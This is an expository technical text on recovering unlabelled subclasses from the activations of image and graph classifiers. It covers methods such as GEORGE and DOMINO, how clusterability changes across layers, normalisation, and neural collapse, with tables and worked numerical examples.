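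Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four datasets. In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so water-birds on land are rare. In U-MNIST the task is to decide whether a digit is below five, and most of the 8s are missing. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. In ISIC the task is to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, and many of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. The table gives performance on the worst subclass. For ISIC, this is the AUC on benign lesions that needed a biopsy to diagnose.

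| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 35% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 30% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 22% |
| ISIC | 0.875 | 0.876 | 1% |

GEORGE reduced the error by 22% on average. Training with the true subclass labels instead of clusters reduced it by 51% on average and raised worst-subclass accuracy on CelebA to 89.3%. GEORGE lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 97.3% to 95.7% on Waterbirds and by less on CelebA and U-MNIST.

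The clusters varied widely in quality. The next table describes the cluster that best matched each subclass. GEORGE reached the levels in the table in every run for three subclasses, in 80% of runs for the 8s and in 70% for the biopsied lesions.

| Subclass | Share of its broad class | Share of the cluster | Proportion captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-birds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Land-birds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
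| Digit 8 | 1% | 54% | 74% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Biopsied benign lesions | 23% | 77% | 92% |

Better clusters didn't lead to larger gains. Retraining helped most on Waterbirds, where most of the images in the matching clusters came from other subclasses. It had no effect on ISIC, where the clusters were good. Even the true labels didn't help there, so the difficult lesions are probably hard to classify from the images.

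GEORGE used the loss component for Waterbirds and CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially means selecting the images that the first classifier got wrong or nearly wrong. The gains on these datasets are therefore poor evidence that the activations contained distinct clusters for each background or sex. On CelebA, GEORGE did worse than the same training method applied to the broad classes or to random groups, so the clusters don't explain the improvement.

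The UMAP clusters reveal more about what the networks had learned. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, GEORGE split the 7s into two groups, one of them containing 7s with a bar through the stem. Nobody had labelled this distinction, and the classifier's accuracy on the barred 7s was below 90%. The architecture mattered too. A small convolutional network, which applies the same local filters across the whole image, clearly separated the digits within a class. A fully connected network trained on the same data and labels separated them much less.

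Sohoni and colleagues also replaced the classifier's activations with those of BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large collection. On CelebA, blond men made up 93% of the best-matching cluster, up from 14%, and worst-subclass accuracy after retraining rose from 53.7% to 87.3%. On the other three datasets, BiT did worse than the classifier's own activations. On U-MNIST, for example, the 8s never formed their own cluster. The silhouette score was lower for BiT on every dataset, including CelebA, so it didn't help in choosing between the two.

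### What an accuracy gap implies

Sohoni and colleagues also give a general argument for expecting subclasses to be separable. Everything the model computes after a given layer is a fixed function of that layer's activations, so the model must be equally accurate on two subclasses of the same broad class if their activations have identical distributions. If it is more accurate on one subclass than the other, those distributions must differ.

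The argument is valid, but the separation it guarantees can be small. Suppose two subclasses have 100 images each, and the model classifies 90 of the first and 60 of the second correctly. Dividing the images into those it got right and those it got wrong gives two groups:

| | First subclass | Second subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong | 10 | 40 |

The second subclass makes up 80% of the errors, but guessing an image's subclass from whether the model classified it correctly would be right for only 130 of the 200 images (65%). The accuracy gap alone doesn't guarantee a better guess than that. The result is worse for rare subclasses. If the second subclass were only 5% of the class, it would account for about 17% of the errors, similar to the share of water-birds on land in GEORGE's cluster.

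Two distributions can also differ without forming separate clusters. They can overlap heavily, with one slightly closer to the decision boundary, and no clustering algorithm would find a gap between them. The argument also doesn't show which property causes the difference. For instance, if patients with chest drains tended to have larger lung collapses, a classifier that responded only to the size of the collapse would also be more accurate on patients with drains, even if it didn't represent the drains at all.

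Equal accuracy, however, is no evidence that a model treats two subclasses alike. In the earlier example of huskies at (5, 5) and pugs at (5, −5), the classifier gets both breeds right every time, but their activations are still far apart. The loss component in GEORGE therefore has the same limitation noted earlier for selecting clusters by error rate.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Even if clusters in the activations match known subclasses, training may not have produced them. A network with random weights still tends to give similar inputs similar activations. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) cites an example from AlexNet, an early image classifier. A small classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights reached 12% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where guessing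 gives 0.1%. The paper attributes this to the convolutional structure, which builds in assumptions that suit images.

Caron and colleagues also list the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each convolutional layer:

| Layer | Random AlexNet | AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 44.2% |
| 4 | 16.3% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 50.5% |

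A linear classifier on the first layer of an untrained network reaches more than half the accuracy it reaches on the first layer of a trained one, compared with little more than a quarter on the fifth layer. These classifiers were trained with labels, so they test decodability, and the figures for clustering could be quite different. But Caron and colleagues found enough structure in random features to start from. Their method, DeepCluster, clusters the features of an untrained network, trains the network to predict the clusters, and repeats. The clusters agree more with the ImageNet labels as training proceeds.

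For some features, it is hard to improve on an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In another test, they used large letters made up of small copies of a different letter, and could decode either letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training a network to recognise one feature generally made the others less decodable, although still above chance. Networks trained on different features resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other in their overall pattern of distances.

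The control for clustering compares the trained network's score with that of a network that has the same architecture but random weights, using the same images and clustering steps. If the trained network's clusters have an AMI of 0.30 with the subclasses and the random network's have 0.25, most of the agreement comes from the inputs and the architecture. The comparison is more reliable with several random networks, since their activations differ.

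This control tests what training added, not what the model uses. A trained network can depend heavily on colour even if colour was just as easy to decode before training. A score below the untrained baseline suggests that training has suppressed the distinction.

### Clustering with an outside encoder

The BiT experiment used an outside encoder, a separate network that turns each input into a vector. As in the study of enlarged hearts described earlier, clusters found this way may reflect distinctions present only in the encoder.

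Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed the best-known method of this type. DOMINO looks for "slices", groups that share an attribute and on which a classifier performs badly. It represents each image by its CLIP vector zᵢ and fits a Gaussian mixture that also takes account of the true label yᵢ and the classifier's prediction ŷᵢ. It maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

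where j runs over the groups. With γ = 0, DOMINO groups images purely by their CLIP vectors. A larger γ favours groups with the same kind of error, such as false alarms. Because CLIP places text in the same space as images, DOMINO can then search a list of phrases for the one that best describes each group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a known slice, from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. DOMINO found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They also compared encoders, keeping the rest of the method fixed, and scored each by the share of the top ten images in a discovered group that belonged to the slice. On photographs with simulated predictions, CLIP scored 0.57 and an untrained network about 0.34. Part of the untrained network's score may come from the labels and predictions, which the mixture also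 uses.

With real classifiers, CLIP and BiT performed equally well on photographs, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, where the classifier had learned to rely on something that usually accompanies the label, such as a chest drain with a collapsed lung. Eyuboglu and colleagues argue that when a classifier relies on such a cue, its activations are likely to encode it. The activations may not encode a slice that is merely rare or has many wrong labels, but an outside encoder can still find it. Outside encoders are therefore better suited to auditing a dataset than to studying the classifier.

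*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of DOMINO that does not use the true labels to images of chest X-rays and skin lesions. One experiment added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, which appeared more often on images of enlarged hearts. The classifier's performance on the discovered groups closely matched its true performance with and without the tag, although the method had no information about where the tags were. This is good evidence that the approach can expose a cue that a classifier uses.

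The unaltered images had no known answer to check against. The method found some groups of X-rays with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were around 90%. The low-accuracy groups didn't correspond to age, sex or ethnicity. Replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images, made little difference.

The most extreme group contained 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions, and the classifier was right about only 5% of them, so it must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. The method groups images partly by prediction, and malignant lesions are very rare in this dataset, so it can produce such a group just by collecting images that the classifier calls malignant. The low accuracy doesn't show that these lesions have anything else in common.

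The separability argument allows some inferences about the classifier from groups found by an outside encoder. If the encoder forms the groups without using the classifier's predictions, and the classifier is more accurate on one group than on another from the same broad class, its activations for the two groups must differ. If the predictions help to form the groups, some difference is built in and the inference is worth little. A more direct check is to test whether a probe or clustering can recover the encoder's groups from the classifier's own activations, and whether it recovers them better than from the activations of an untrained copy of the network.

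## How clusters change from shallow to deep layers

The clusters found in a classifier's activations can depend on the layer. Shallow layers of an image network tend to group photographs by colour, texture and background, while deep layers tend to group them by the objects they show, though the change between them is uneven. The best layer for finding unlabelled subclasses also depends on the architecture and on how alike the subclasses look.

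### From edges to objects

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter's responses form a grid of numbers called a channel. The receptive field of a number in this grid is the area of the photograph that can affect it. If every filter covers 3 × 3 positions, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels after one layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, an area that small can hold an edge or a spot of colour but not a dog's face, so no filter in these layers can respond specifically to dogs.

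Shallow features are also useful for every class. Training adjusts each filter to reduce errors across all classes, and an edge detector helps identify ships and chairs as much as dogs. Later layers can combine these general features into more specific ones.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) showed this progression by tracing strong activations in an eight-layer ImageNet classifier back to the pixels that caused them. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third responded to textures such as mesh and printed text, and those in the fourth to parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. The fifth layer had channels for whole objects in varied poses. A deep layer can still group images by background, though, as one fifth-layer channel responded to the grass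 behind the objects in photographs that otherwise seemed to have little in common.

Some information also fades with depth. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the activations changed from dog to dog (lower scores mean more consistent). In the fifth layer, the scores were 0.067 to 0.079 for an eye or the nose and 0.107 for random areas. The difference had almost disappeared by the seventh layer, where the scores were 0.068 to 0.069 for an eye or the nose and 0.073 for random areas. They suggest that the upper layers may instead be separating breeds, which were among the network's training labels.

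*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) found a similar pattern in InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. It mapped activation vectors taken from one position in each of a million photographs. An early layer mostly represented textures and simple patterns. A middle layer represented things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water. Sand and water were separate there, and both counted towards the class "sandbar". In a late layer, they had merged into a single activation. A distinction can be clear at one layer and disappear at a later one when the label doesn't require it.

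Vision Transformers show the same progression, so small receptive fields can't be the whole explanation. These networks cut an image into patches, and each patch can draw on information from all the others from the first layer. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to label individual neurons in four Vision Transformers with common English words. Colour words were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last, where animals, plants and objects dominated. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels and late layers about twice as many, although the number of neurons with a reliable label hardly changed. Perhaps recognising an object takes several steps of computation, even when the first step can use the whole image.

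Repeated labels could affect clustering directly. In one of the transformers, 19 neurons in the first layer had the label "green". If they all respond in the same way, green counts 19 times in the squared distance between two activation vectors, and clusters at that layer will tend to separate inputs by that feature.

Clustering whole images gives similar results, at least in selected examples. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) applied HDBSCAN to the activations of several networks. In the first layer of a small digit classifier, handwritten 1s formed three clusters: left-leaning, right-leaning and upright. In progressively deeper layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, a group of dog photographs clustered first with other brown and white animals, then with furry animals, and finally with images that the network classified as dogs, including one bird and one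 horse.

Shallow layers generally gave fewer clusters, and these were harder to interpret. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest this is because many dog photographs share grass, fur and a snout, but few share the same mixture of colours and line directions.

### Position and pooling

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each channel, so an experimenter has to turn these grids into one vector before clustering. Flattening joins all the numbers end to end and keeps every position separate. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 channels of 55 × 55 positions, so flattening it produces a vector of 290,400 numbers. Average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, which produces a vector of 96 numbers.

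Suppose that a channel detects stripes at four positions in three images:

| Image | Responses | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes on the left | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Stripes on the right | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Faint stripes everywhere | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

After flattening, the first two images are 11.3 apart, while the first and third are only 6.9 apart. The striped rows of pixels earlier had the same problem, but these numbers come from a network. Average pooling removes the effect of position, but it also gives all three images the same values. Taking the maximum, or adding the standard deviation to the mean, keeps the first two together and separates the third.

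Bäuerle and colleagues compared these options on Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. HDBSCAN found few clusters when they kept the positions, and the most when they used the mean, with or without the standard deviation. More clusters aren't necessarily better, but the contents also differed. At an early layer, using the maximum grouped photographs with artificial white backgrounds with others that just had bright areas. Using the mean split the white-background photographs among three similar clusters, and adding the standard deviation put most of them in one cluster.

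Flattening probably does the most harm in shallow layers. When Zeiler and Fergus slightly shifted or rescaled five images, the activation vectors changed greatly in the first layer but much less in the seventh. Rotating the images, however, generally changed the network's output as well.

Pooling is the wrong choice when the subconcepts of interest differ in position. For example, averaging could hide whether the left or right lung has collapsed, unless some channels respond to only one side. An experimenter comparing layers should also pool them all the same way, because otherwise a difference between two layers may come from the pooling.

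### Where labelled classes separate

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, used 300 ImageNet classes with 300 images each. They studied ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier with 152 layers, and measured the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to its class:

χ = (1/N) Σᵢ (nᵢ/k)

Here N is the number of images, k is the number of neighbours considered per image (30 here), and nᵢ is how many of those neighbours are in the same class as image i. Random neighbours would give a score of about 0.003. The score was still only 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 over the last ten layers. Other ResNets and VGG networks (an older design) also showed a late, sharp rise.

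An image's neighbours changed gradually for most of the network and then abruptly. Between layers 10 and 142, it took 20 to 30 layers for half of them to change. At layer 142, 45% changed within a single layer.

Doimo and colleagues also looked for clusters without using labels. Their algorithm estimates how crowded the space is around each image and finds the peaks in density. It assigns every other image to the same peak as its nearest neighbour in a denser area, then merges peaks if the dip between them could be due to chance.

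At the input, the images formed two main peaks, roughly light images and dark ones. By layer 34 the network had removed this division, and all the images formed a single mass. Very simple images, such as a blob on a plain background, were at its centre, and one of them was a near neighbour of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Two large peaks appeared again by layer 97, and at layer 142 the two peaks were animals and artefacts. Groups of similar classes appeared next, and single classes separated only near the output.

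Doimo and colleagues found a single mass at layer 34, while Bäuerle and colleagues found colour clusters in shallow layers. This difference may arise because Doimo and colleagues kept the positions, giving vectors with up to hundreds of thousands of entries. Bäuerle and colleagues also found few clusters when they kept the positions. K-means always returns clusters, so it would have returned them at layer 34 too.

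ResNet-152 had learned from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, so it had to tell apart the classes that separated last. A network trained on the single label "dog" might never separate them.

### Training on broad classes only

Nguyen and Kornblith tested this directly, by training networks on broad labels and checking each layer for the subclasses. Their images came from BREEDS, a reorganised part of ImageNet. WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's categories, sometimes groups things by an abstract idea, so that umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings". BREEDS puts classes together only if they have something visual in common. Nguyen and Kornblith used three datasets, with four subclasses in every broad class:

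| Dataset | Broad classes | Examples | Training images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 17 | dogs, crabs, butterflies | 88,000 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | boats, hats, chairs | 135,000 |
| Entity-13 | 13 | birds, garments, furniture | 68,000 |

After training, they took the validation images of one broad class at a time, recorded the activations at a layer and scaled each vector to length 1. They then used Ward's method to group the vectors into between 4 and 40 clusters. The larger numbers allow distinctions finer than the ImageNet classes. They compared the clusters with the subclasses using AMI and purity, and the two measures gave very similar patterns.

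They chose Ward's method after a preliminary test on the penultimate layer of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The test used vectors they hadn't scaled:

| Method | Purity on Entity-13 | Purity on Living-17 | Purity on Nonliving-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
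| Ward's method | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Merging by average distance | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.303 |
| Merging by smallest distance | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.266 |

Ward's method and k-means performed about equally well, but Ward's method gives the same result every time. All the scores are low, so the clusters recovered only a small part of the subclass structure. With four equal subclasses, a single cluster containing everything would score 0.25. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so four subclasses have 200 images, and dividing these at random into four equal clusters would score about 0.31.

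Clusterability generally rose with depth in all the networks, but unevenly. In ResNet-50, even neighbouring layers within one block could differ noticeably. Nguyen and Kornblith also trained linear probes to predict the subclasses, and their accuracy rose almost steadily from layer to layer, so the most accurate probe was not always at the layer with the best clusters.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) makes a similar comparison in ResNet-152 and explains why the two measures can differ. A probe is trained on labels, so it can draw a boundary through a region where the points are evenly spread. A density-based algorithm can't, because it needs a drop in density to separate clusters. If a layer moved huskies and pugs to opposite sides of one continuous cloud, a probe could separate them perfectly, but the algorithm would not find separate clusters.

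The best layer depended on the architecture. In ResNet-50, clusterability tended to peak at the end. In VGG-16, it peaked at the first fully connected layer and was lower at the second, so the penultimate layer, the usual choice, was not the best. Results also varied with the stage of training. On the natural hierarchies, AMI at most layers of VGG-16 fluctuated throughout the 400 passes through the data, so two checkpoints of the same model could give different results.

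### Normalisation and Vision Transformers

VGG-16 differs from ResNet-50 in two main ways. It lacks residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and it lacks batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over a batch of inputs:

BN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

The network learns γ and β during training. Layer normalisation is similar but rescales a layer's units using one input at a time.

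Nguyen and Kornblith added each kind to VGG-16. Both improved clustering in the intermediate layers, batch normalisation apparently more so. But batch normalisation only moved the peak AMI to an earlier layer and didn't raise it. The intermediate layers may have improved because rescaling stops a few channels with large values from dominating the distances. Nguyen and Kornblith call the pattern puzzling and don't explain it.

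They also trained a Vision Transformer, ViT-B. Its best layer had a lower AMI than ResNet-50's. However, it was also a worse classifier, as their figures for accuracy on the broad classes show. (In the shuffled version of Entity-13, each broad class is a random mixture of subclasses.)

| Network | Entity-13 | Shuffled Entity-13 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% |
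| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 86.6% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16 with layer normalisation | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| ViT-B | 81.3% | 72.6% |

The Vision Transformer and ResNet here differ in accuracy by 11 points on Entity-13 and almost 16 on the shuffled version, although the paper's summary compares Vision Transformers with "similarly performing ResNets". The transformer's weaker clusters may therefore come partly from weaker training. Architecture could still play a role, because ViT-B also had a lower peak AMI than VGG-16 on the shuffled data, where their accuracies were only four points apart. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a transformer and a ResNet of equal accuracy.

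Later work on batch normalisation used training labels instead of hidden subclasses. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained a small network on MNIST and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with and without batch normalisation, four times each. They averaged each channel over its positions, scaled the vectors to length 1 and calculated the Davies–Bouldin index:

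DBI = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (sᵢ + sⱼ)/dᵢⱼ

Here k is the number of clusters, sᵢ is the average spread of cluster i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of clusters i and j. Two clusters, each with a spread of 1 and with centres 4 apart, score 0.5. Lower scores mean tighter, better-separated clusters.

When Potgieter and colleagues treated each of the ten classes as a cluster, the index generally improved with depth. It was also generally better with batch normalisation, except at layers 11 and 12 of VGG-16. When k-means formed the clusters without labels, the advantage of batch normalisation was less clear until the last layer.

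Batch normalisation also raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.4% to 86.0%, so the better clusters may be partly due to a better classifier. This is less of a concern for Nguyen and Kornblith's result on Entity-13, where batch normalisation changed VGG-16's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Potgieter and colleagues also tried every number of clusters from 2 to 15 at each layer and kept the one with the best index. The best number was small in the early layers and reached ten, the number of labels, in the final layers. This fits neural collapse, and it means an index of this kind, applied to all the classes together in the last layer, is likely to score clusters that match the labels above any finer groups. The effect may be especially strong here because they used training images, which the networks classified almost perfectly.

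### Unrelated subclasses under one label

Nguyen and Kornblith saw the largest effect when they changed the labels. Subclasses separated much better when those under one label had little in common. To create such labels, the researchers randomly assigned the 52 subclasses of Entity-13 to 13 broad classes, keeping four in each, so one label might cover a snake, a sofa, a coat and a lorry.

AMI rose across the layers of both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, usually most sharply near the end of the network. The same pattern appeared on a shuffled version of Living-17. In VGG-16, AMI stayed mostly unchanged after the first quarter of training, except in the fully connected layers, where it continued to rise.

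The rise in AMI may come from separate features for each subclass, as Nguyen and Kornblith suggest. But snakes and sofas are easier to separate than four kinds of bird even before training, so part of the rise could come from the images themselves. The gains are concentrated in late layers, which suggests that training also contributed. Clustering the same shuffled classes in an untrained network would show how much of the rise is due to training.

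Clustering is more likely to recover subclasses from a mixed category than from a natural one. The CIFAR-100 class that combines clouds, forests, mountains and seas is a promising candidate, unlike a class of similar dog breeds. A low AMI on the dogs would not prove that the layer has no clusters, because the activations might cluster by pose or background instead of breed.

### Similar scores, different clusters

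Nguyen and Kornblith trained each network three times from different random starting weights. The AMI at each layer was very similar from run to run, but the clusters had low agreement between runs at most layers, as measured by the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

This is possible because AMI only measures agreement with the subclasses. Suppose that dogs A to D are huskies and E to H are pugs, and two runs each produce two clusters:

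| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A, B, C, E | D, F, G, H |
| Run 2 | A, B, D, F | C, E, G, H |

Each run puts one husky and one pug in the wrong cluster, so both runs have the same AMI and an ARI of 0.125 with the breeds. But each cluster from run 1 shares only two dogs with each cluster from run 2, so the ARI between the runs is −0.17, which is worse than chance.

Ward's method is deterministic, so the disagreement came from differences in the networks' activations. The networks may have learned different distinctions, or they may have learned similar ones with no clear gaps between the groups, so that small differences in the activations could change many cluster assignments. In either case, one run's clusters are poor evidence of what another network of the same design would learn.

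Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that clusters reflect something the network learned. For VGG-16 on the natural hierarchies, agreement was highest at the first convolutional layer, where clusterability is usually low. Runs could agree there just because the images differ in colour or contrast. On shuffled Entity-13, agreement between runs and AMI with the subclasses were both high near the end of the network, including at VGG-16's first fully connected layer. Clusters that score well on both measures are stronger evidence of a learned distinction.

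### Loss functions and other datasets

The choice of loss function mainly affected the last layers. Nguyen and Kornblith compared softmax cross-entropy with squared error, which penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs and their targets. They found similar AMI for both losses through most of ResNet-50, but with squared error AMI dropped in the last few layers, steeply on shuffled Entity-13. They suggest that squared error makes the network fit the training labels too closely.

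Squared error also did worst of the nine training methods on outside datasets, which covered flowers, aerial photographs of land use, cars, and cat and dog breeds. Networks trained on ImageNet recovered many of the classes in these datasets, but not the 196 models of car. ImageNet has only general labels for cars, such as "sports car".

Training without labels could still produce good clusters. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels produced purer clusters than networks trained with labels on the smaller BREEDS datasets. Among networks trained on the full ImageNet, labels did improve the clusters for the cars and the breeds.

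### A graph network where depth helps less

The pattern may not carry over to other kinds of network. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) clustered activations in graph neural networks, which classify the connected points, or nodes, of a graph. Each convolutional layer combines a node's vector with those of its neighbours, so a node's receptive field extends one connection further with each layer.

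One of their test cases, BA-Shapes, is an artificial graph of 700 nodes, with 80 "houses" of five nodes each attached to a base graph. The model learns to label each node as part of the base or as the top, middle or bottom of a house. Magister and colleagues listed eight finer concepts they expected to find, such as a bottom node on the side of the house nearest the base.

They ran k-means on the activations of each layer, either directly or after reducing the dimensions with PCA, UMAP or t-SNE (another method that tries to keep neighbouring points together). The table gives the number of the eight concepts they recognised among the clusters:

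| Layer | Direct | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With t-SNE, the first three layers were equally good, and Magister and colleagues concluded that this refuted their assumption that clustering improves in higher layers. They thought the assumption still held for the other methods, but in all four columns the last layer did worse than the one before it.

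Their other measures show different trends. "Completeness" is how accurately a decision tree can predict a node's training label from its cluster. With k-means on unreduced activations, it rose from 0.612 in the first layer to 0.964 in the final convolutional layer. But a tree can predict the label "bottom" without information about which side of the house a node is on, so completeness can increase while finer distinctions disappear.

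Magister and colleagues use "purity" to mean how similar the surroundings of a cluster's nodes are. They took the three nodes nearest the cluster's centre and counted the changes needed to turn one node's surroundings into another's, so 0 is the best score. For the unreduced activations, the second and third layers scored best, both averaging 0, while the first, fourth and fifth averaged 2.25, 3.5 and 5.4.

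The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of layer. Ward's method and DBSCAN found none of the eight concepts at any layer, because they grouped nodes from the same house instead of nodes with the same role in different houses. Magister and colleagues recommend k-means on the later convolutional layers, based mainly on completeness. The case for using such deep layers is weaker if the aim is to find distinctions within a label, although the counts come from one small artificial graph and depend on how Magister and colleagues interpreted the clusters.

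## Why deep layers mirror the labels, and what survives

Late in training, a classifier's deepest activations tend to group by label, which is the main reason to doubt that they can reveal subclasses. But they rarely do so completely, and two subclasses can form distinct clusters even when they are very close together compared with the distance between classes.

### Why same-label activations converge

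The last step of most classifiers is linear. If h is the activation vector at the last hidden layer, the score for class c is w꜀·h + b꜀, where the network learns the weights w꜀ and the constant b꜀. After softmax, the cross-entropy loss for one input is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. With two classes, of which class 1 is correct, the loss falls fastest if h moves in proportion to

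(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)

Training pushes all inputs labeled "dog" in the same direction, whether they show huskies or pugs. The push is ten times as strong for a dog at p = 0.9 as for one at p = 0.99, so the dogs with the lowest p tend to catch up. The loss never reaches zero, so the push continues even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

Coarse labels provide no force in the opposite direction. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss for fine labels into the loss for coarse labels plus a term for confusing subclasses within a class. Suppose a model trained on breeds gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 0.45 for "husky" and 0.45 for "pug", and so 0.9 for "dog". Its loss is

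−log 0.45 = −log 0.9 − log 0.5, or 0.80 = 0.11 + 0.69

Most of the loss comes from confusing the breeds. A model trained only on "dog" has just the 0.11 to reduce.

A simplified theory explains why activations might end up at exactly one point per label. The unconstrained-features model ignores the inputs and lets training choose each activation vector freely, with a penalty on long vectors. Each input then contributes

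loss(Wh + b, y) + λ‖h‖²

where W and b hold the weights and constants of all the classes, y is the label and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a given classifier, this is the same function of h for every input labelled y, and it has a single lowest point, so the best place for all those inputs is that point. According to the summary in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), theorists have proved that the optimum has this collapsed form for both cross-entropy and squared error.

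A real network's activations can't take arbitrary values, because the network has to compute them from the inputs. Two photographs that look very different may be hard to map to exactly the same point. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) points out that analyses of this kind use only the labels, so they can't predict how the data affect the extent of the collapse.

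### Neural collapse and NC1

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the effect in three families of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, a period they call the terminal phase. They found four changes at the last hidden layer, which together they named neural collapse:

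- **NC1.** Activations with the same label shrink towards their class mean.
- **NC2.** Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), so two classes point in opposite directions and three are 120° apart.
- **NC3.** The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
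- **NC4.** The classifier comes to choose whichever class has the nearest mean.

NC1 is the one that threatens subclasses. Papyan and colleagues measured it as

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

- C is the number of classes.
- Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ꜀)(h − μ꜀)ᵀ over the training inputs, where μ꜀ is the mean activation vector of the input's class.
- Σ_B is the between-class covariance, the average of (μ꜀ − μ_G)(μ꜀ − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes, where μ_G is the overall mean.
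- The symbol † marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is non-zero and gives zero in all others.
- Tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

The result measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and 0 means complete collapse. It kept falling well into the terminal phase.

### Small gaps can still be clear gaps

An example with a single unit shows how little a low NC1 rules out. Suppose there are two classes, with means at +10 and −10. Each has two equally common subclasses, 0.1 above and 0.1 below the class mean, and every activation also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. In one dimension the covariances are just variances:

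- Within classes: 0.1² + 0.02² = 0.0104
- Between classes: 10² = 100
- NC1 = ½ × 0.0104/100 ≈ 0.00005

By this measure the collapse is almost total. Yet the subclasses of the positive class are still 0.2 apart, at 9.9 and 10.1, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise. A boundary halfway between them would misplace fewer than one input in a million.

Whether clustering finds the subclasses depends on which inputs are clustered. K-means with two clusters will split the full dataset into the two classes, but if it is run on the positive class alone, it will split that class into its two subclasses. Using four clusters on all the data could also find the subclasses. However, the average silhouette score is about 0.99 for two clusters and 0.89 for four, so an experimenter who used it to choose the number of clusters would pick two and recover only the class labels.

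Some routine processing steps can also erase such a small gap. Dividing each vector by its length turns every positive activation in this one-unit example into 1, though with more units it removes only differences in length. Rounding to the 16-bit format bfloat16 can also erase the gap, because the format's values near 10 are about 0.06 apart. Subclasses at 9.98 and 10.02 would both become 10.

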